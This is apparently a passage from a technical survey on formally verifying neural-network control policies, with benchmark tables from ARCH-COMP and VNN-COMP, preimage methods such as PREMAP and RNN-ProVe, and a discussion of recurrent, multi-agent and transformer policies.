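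Verification with an invariant needs no time horizon. The *cersyve* benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues contains nine control tasks, each with a trained function that marks a set of states. The benchmark combines this function, the policy and the equations of motion into a single network. A one-step verifier then checks, over the whole state space, that the marked set is an invariant and contains no unsafe states.

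The main families of methods pay for size in different ways:

| Method | Larger network | More state variables | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | slower query for each cell | exponentially more cells | little extra work |
| Step-by-step enclosures | slower pass at each step | often exponentially more pieces | errors compound |
| One MILP problem for all steps | up to exponentially slower | more constraints | another copy of the network per step |
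| Template polyhedra with MILP | up to exponentially slower per face | more faces and more regions | more regions until the search closes |
| Predicate abstraction | slower solver call per transition | more conditions, with up to 2^k regions for k of them | no extra work, as the proof covers all time |
| Networks with boxes as input | one ordinary run per box | exponentially more boxes | little extra work on a fixed grid |

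### The largest closed-loop proofs

The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table gives times for three of the tools on some of the benchmarks. It omits the fourth, immrax, which analyses slightly different systems.

| Problem | State variables | Layers × units | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
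|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

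Cart-pole has the longest horizon because its controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. Only CORA produced a proof, which took 227 seconds. It first had to shrink the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its width, so the proof covers 2.6% of the original starting region by volume.

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables, but no tool has solved it. The spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but the starting region probably matters as much. At the starting point closest to the target, the fastest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is even 2% too wide overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays below the limit when the starting velocities were half as large.

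The problems were the same as in 2025, and essentially the same ones were solved, though some proofs became faster. For instance, JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

Results also depend on how the problem represents time. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, no tool could prove the quadrotor claim for a version in which the state changes in discrete steps. CORA's 33-second proof is for a continuous-time version, which is a different system, so the two results don't contradict each other.

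Other recent closed-loop proofs use networks of similar size. The 2025 work on temporal logic used up to two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the 2026 work on planning with failure probabilities used layers of at most 64 units.

One-step verifiers handle much larger networks. The largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the quadrotor controller, which has about 9,300. But this ratio overstates the difference, because the size of the region limits one-step verification too. For the largest network, the verifier checks only small changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. The *cersyve* networks, for which the verifier has to cover a whole state space of two to six variables, have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

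Marzari and colleagues point out a lack of standard closed-loop benchmarks. The ARCH-COMP problems partly make up for this, since all the tools run on the same hardware and the problems stay the same from year to year. But they don't represent reinforcement learning well, because most of the controllers were trained to imitate an existing controller and none of the problems has a policy that samples its actions.

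The tools also do not always verify the same claim. immrax assumes the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates its claim, while the other three tools prove it for the original system. In the aircraft problem, the claim should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools fix a rule, such as always taking the middle acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues suggest creating a common file format for closed-loop problems, which would make such differences easier to spot.

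### Finding every state where the policy takes an action

The methods so far start from a region and check what the policy does there. The inverse problem is to find every state in which the policy takes a given action. This set of states is called the action's preimage. A developer can use it to see where a policy goes wrong, collect more training data there, or decide where a backup controller should take over.

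In the running example, the policy goes right for states in [0, 2] that are below 0.5. For the notched network, the preimage also includes the states between 1.9045 and 1.9055.

Computing the size of a preimage is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Computer scientists consider counting solutions harder than finding out whether one exists. An exact method splits the state space into polyhedra on which the network is linear and keeps those where the network takes the given action. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports that this method could not handle the reinforcement learning controllers in its tests, including a cart-pole network with two layers of 64 units.

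*PREMAP* (2024) computes an under-approximation instead, a set of polyhedra that lies entirely inside the preimage. The polyhedra don't overlap, so their volumes add up to a proved lower bound on how much of the region leads to the action. PREMAP took 12 seconds to prove that a cart-pole policy pushes left in at least 90% of a region where it should. The corresponding proof for firing a lunar lander's main engine took 429 seconds.

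Two newer methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, use sampling and allow a small error. The results below are from Marzari and colleagues. VCAS is a vertical collision-avoidance task, and Dubins rejoin is a task in which an aircraft has to rejoin a formation. Coverage is the share of the preimage that a method found, and error is the share of its answer that lies outside the preimage.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
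|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
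| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe has the clearest advantage on Dubins rejoin, where it found more of the preimage than PREMAP in a tenth of the time. On the lunar lander it was only slightly faster than PREMAP and much slower than ε-ProVe.

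The methods also differ in how many regions they need. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives 131 regions for the exact answer on VCAS and 15 for PREMAP's. On Dubins rejoin, PREMAP needed 1,002 regions, which is too many for a person to inspect. On cart-pole, RF-ProVe needed 22 regions and PREMAP needed 66.

The methods give different guarantees. The exact answer contains every state where the policy takes the action and no others. PREMAP lists only states where the policy takes the action, but it misses some. The two sampling methods also miss some, and they include a few states where the policy doesn't take the action, with a statistical bound on how many.

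High coverage can still miss the states that matter most. For the notched network, the interval [0, 0.5) covers 99.8% of the preimage of "right" in [0, 2]. The missing 0.2% is the notch, which contains the only states where going right is dangerous.

A safety proof needs an over-approximation of the states with a bad action. One way to get it is to run PREMAP on the good actions and treat every state it does not list as possibly bad. In the example, if PREMAP listed 90% of the states where the policy goes left, the notch would be among the unlisted states, and a verifier could examine those more closely. The sampling methods can't provide such a proof, since some states they list as good may be bad.

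Marzari and colleagues describe their figures as coverage of the unsafe preimage. For cart-pole and the lunar lander, however, *PREMAP* presents the sets as states where the policy takes the correct action. The difference doesn't affect the running times, but the coverage figures don't measure how often these policies are unsafe.

### Policies with memory

If a policy is recurrent, the regions must also cover its hidden state, the list of numbers it uses as memory. With four state variables and 32 memory units, each region has 36 dimensions.

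Boxes are especially loose here because they include memories that no history could produce. Suppose a policy records its last move in two memory units, setting m1 to 1 if the move was left, m2 to 1 if it was right, and the other unit to 0. After the first move, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), which would mean the last move was both left and right. If the network does something dangerous only when m1 + m2 is above 1.5, a verifier that uses this box raises a false alarm.

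Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to leave out impossible memories. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has three steps:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a given hidden state can occur in a given state of the environment.
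3. For a state of interest, draw random hidden states, discard those that the classifier rejects, and run the policy on the rest. The result is the share that leads to an undesired action.

RNN-ProVe was tested on navigation in small grid worlds, where the undesired action is one that leads to a collision, and on a task where two agents have to push a box together. The table compares it with an exact method that uses the same classifier and with random sampling without a classifier. RNN-ProVe's results are for a million samples.

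| Task | Memory units | Exact method | Sampling, no classifier | RNN-ProVe | Stated error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.4% in 216 s | 23.9% | 1.4% | 1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 21.2% | 13.4% | 1.1 points |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | over 45 minutes | 4.9% | 0.8% | 2.6 points |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | - | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
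| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | - | 1.7% | 2.1 points |

Each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, not counting classifier training. Without the classifier, sampling greatly overestimated the risk, because most of the sampled memories could not occur. On the 4 × 4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini also replaced the classifier with an exact test of which memories are possible, and this hardly changed the exact method's result.

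For the 16 × 16 grid and both box-pushing tasks, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate. The shares count possible memories, however rarely each one occurs in practice, so they are not collision rates.

The guarantee itself has a gap. Marzari and Marchesini use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, to work out how many samples they need:

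N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the allowed error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For an error of 2 percentage points and a δ of 0.0005, this gives about 10,400 samples. The classifier's error rate is then added to the total error. But that rate is a share of all the cases it classifies, while the estimate is a share of only those it accepts. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.6% of test cases and accepted about 13% of the random samples. If all its errors were false acceptances and occurred at the same rate among the random samples, they would make up about 13% of the accepted ones. The estimate could then be wrong by far more than the stated 2.6 points. The close match with the exact method on the two smaller grids is better evidence of the estimate's accuracy than the theorem, though the exact method used the same classifier on the 8 × 8 grid.

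RNN-ProVe also covers only one decision at a time, and only in environments with discrete states, actions and observations. The exact closed-loop checks done on recurrent policies in 2025 give stronger guarantees, but they took about nine minutes for ten steps.

### Several agents, images and transformers

The state in a closed-loop proof about a team has to include every agent's variables. Three vehicles with four variables each give a 12-variable state, the same size as the quadrotor's.

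Checking each agent separately avoids this growth but can miss failures of the team. Two cars may each follow the rule "enter the junction if it is empty" and still collide by entering at the same time. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open problem when separate checks are enough. For box pushing, RNN-ProVe reports the share for the worse of the two agents. This can understate the risk to the team. If each agent fails on a different 1% of occasions, the team fails on 2%.

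A network that takes images has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually consider only tiny changes to the image. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests image classifiers for indoor robots on pictures of 32 by 56 pixels and allows camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The robot arm policy trained with sets allowed for a shift of one millimetre, but its guarantee was statistical.

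A trained image generator can reduce the number of inputs. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. With a generator placed before the controller, the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for other variation in the image. The combined network has 203,000 parameters, about 20 times as many as the quadrotor controller. The verifier has to prove that, in each region, the steering command stays within a fixed distance of a linear rule. A closed-loop tool can then use the rule and treat that distance as a disturbance, without analysing the large network. Here too, the proof covers only the generator's images.

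Marzari and colleagues give two reasons why transformers are difficult to verify. The attention layers are not piecewise linear, so exact methods for ReLU networks do not apply, and the input can be a history of any length. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025 have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier has to prove that a change of 1/255 in each pixel's brightness does not alter the classification. All the controllers in ARCH-COMP are feedforward networks, so its results provide no evidence about transformers in a closed loop.
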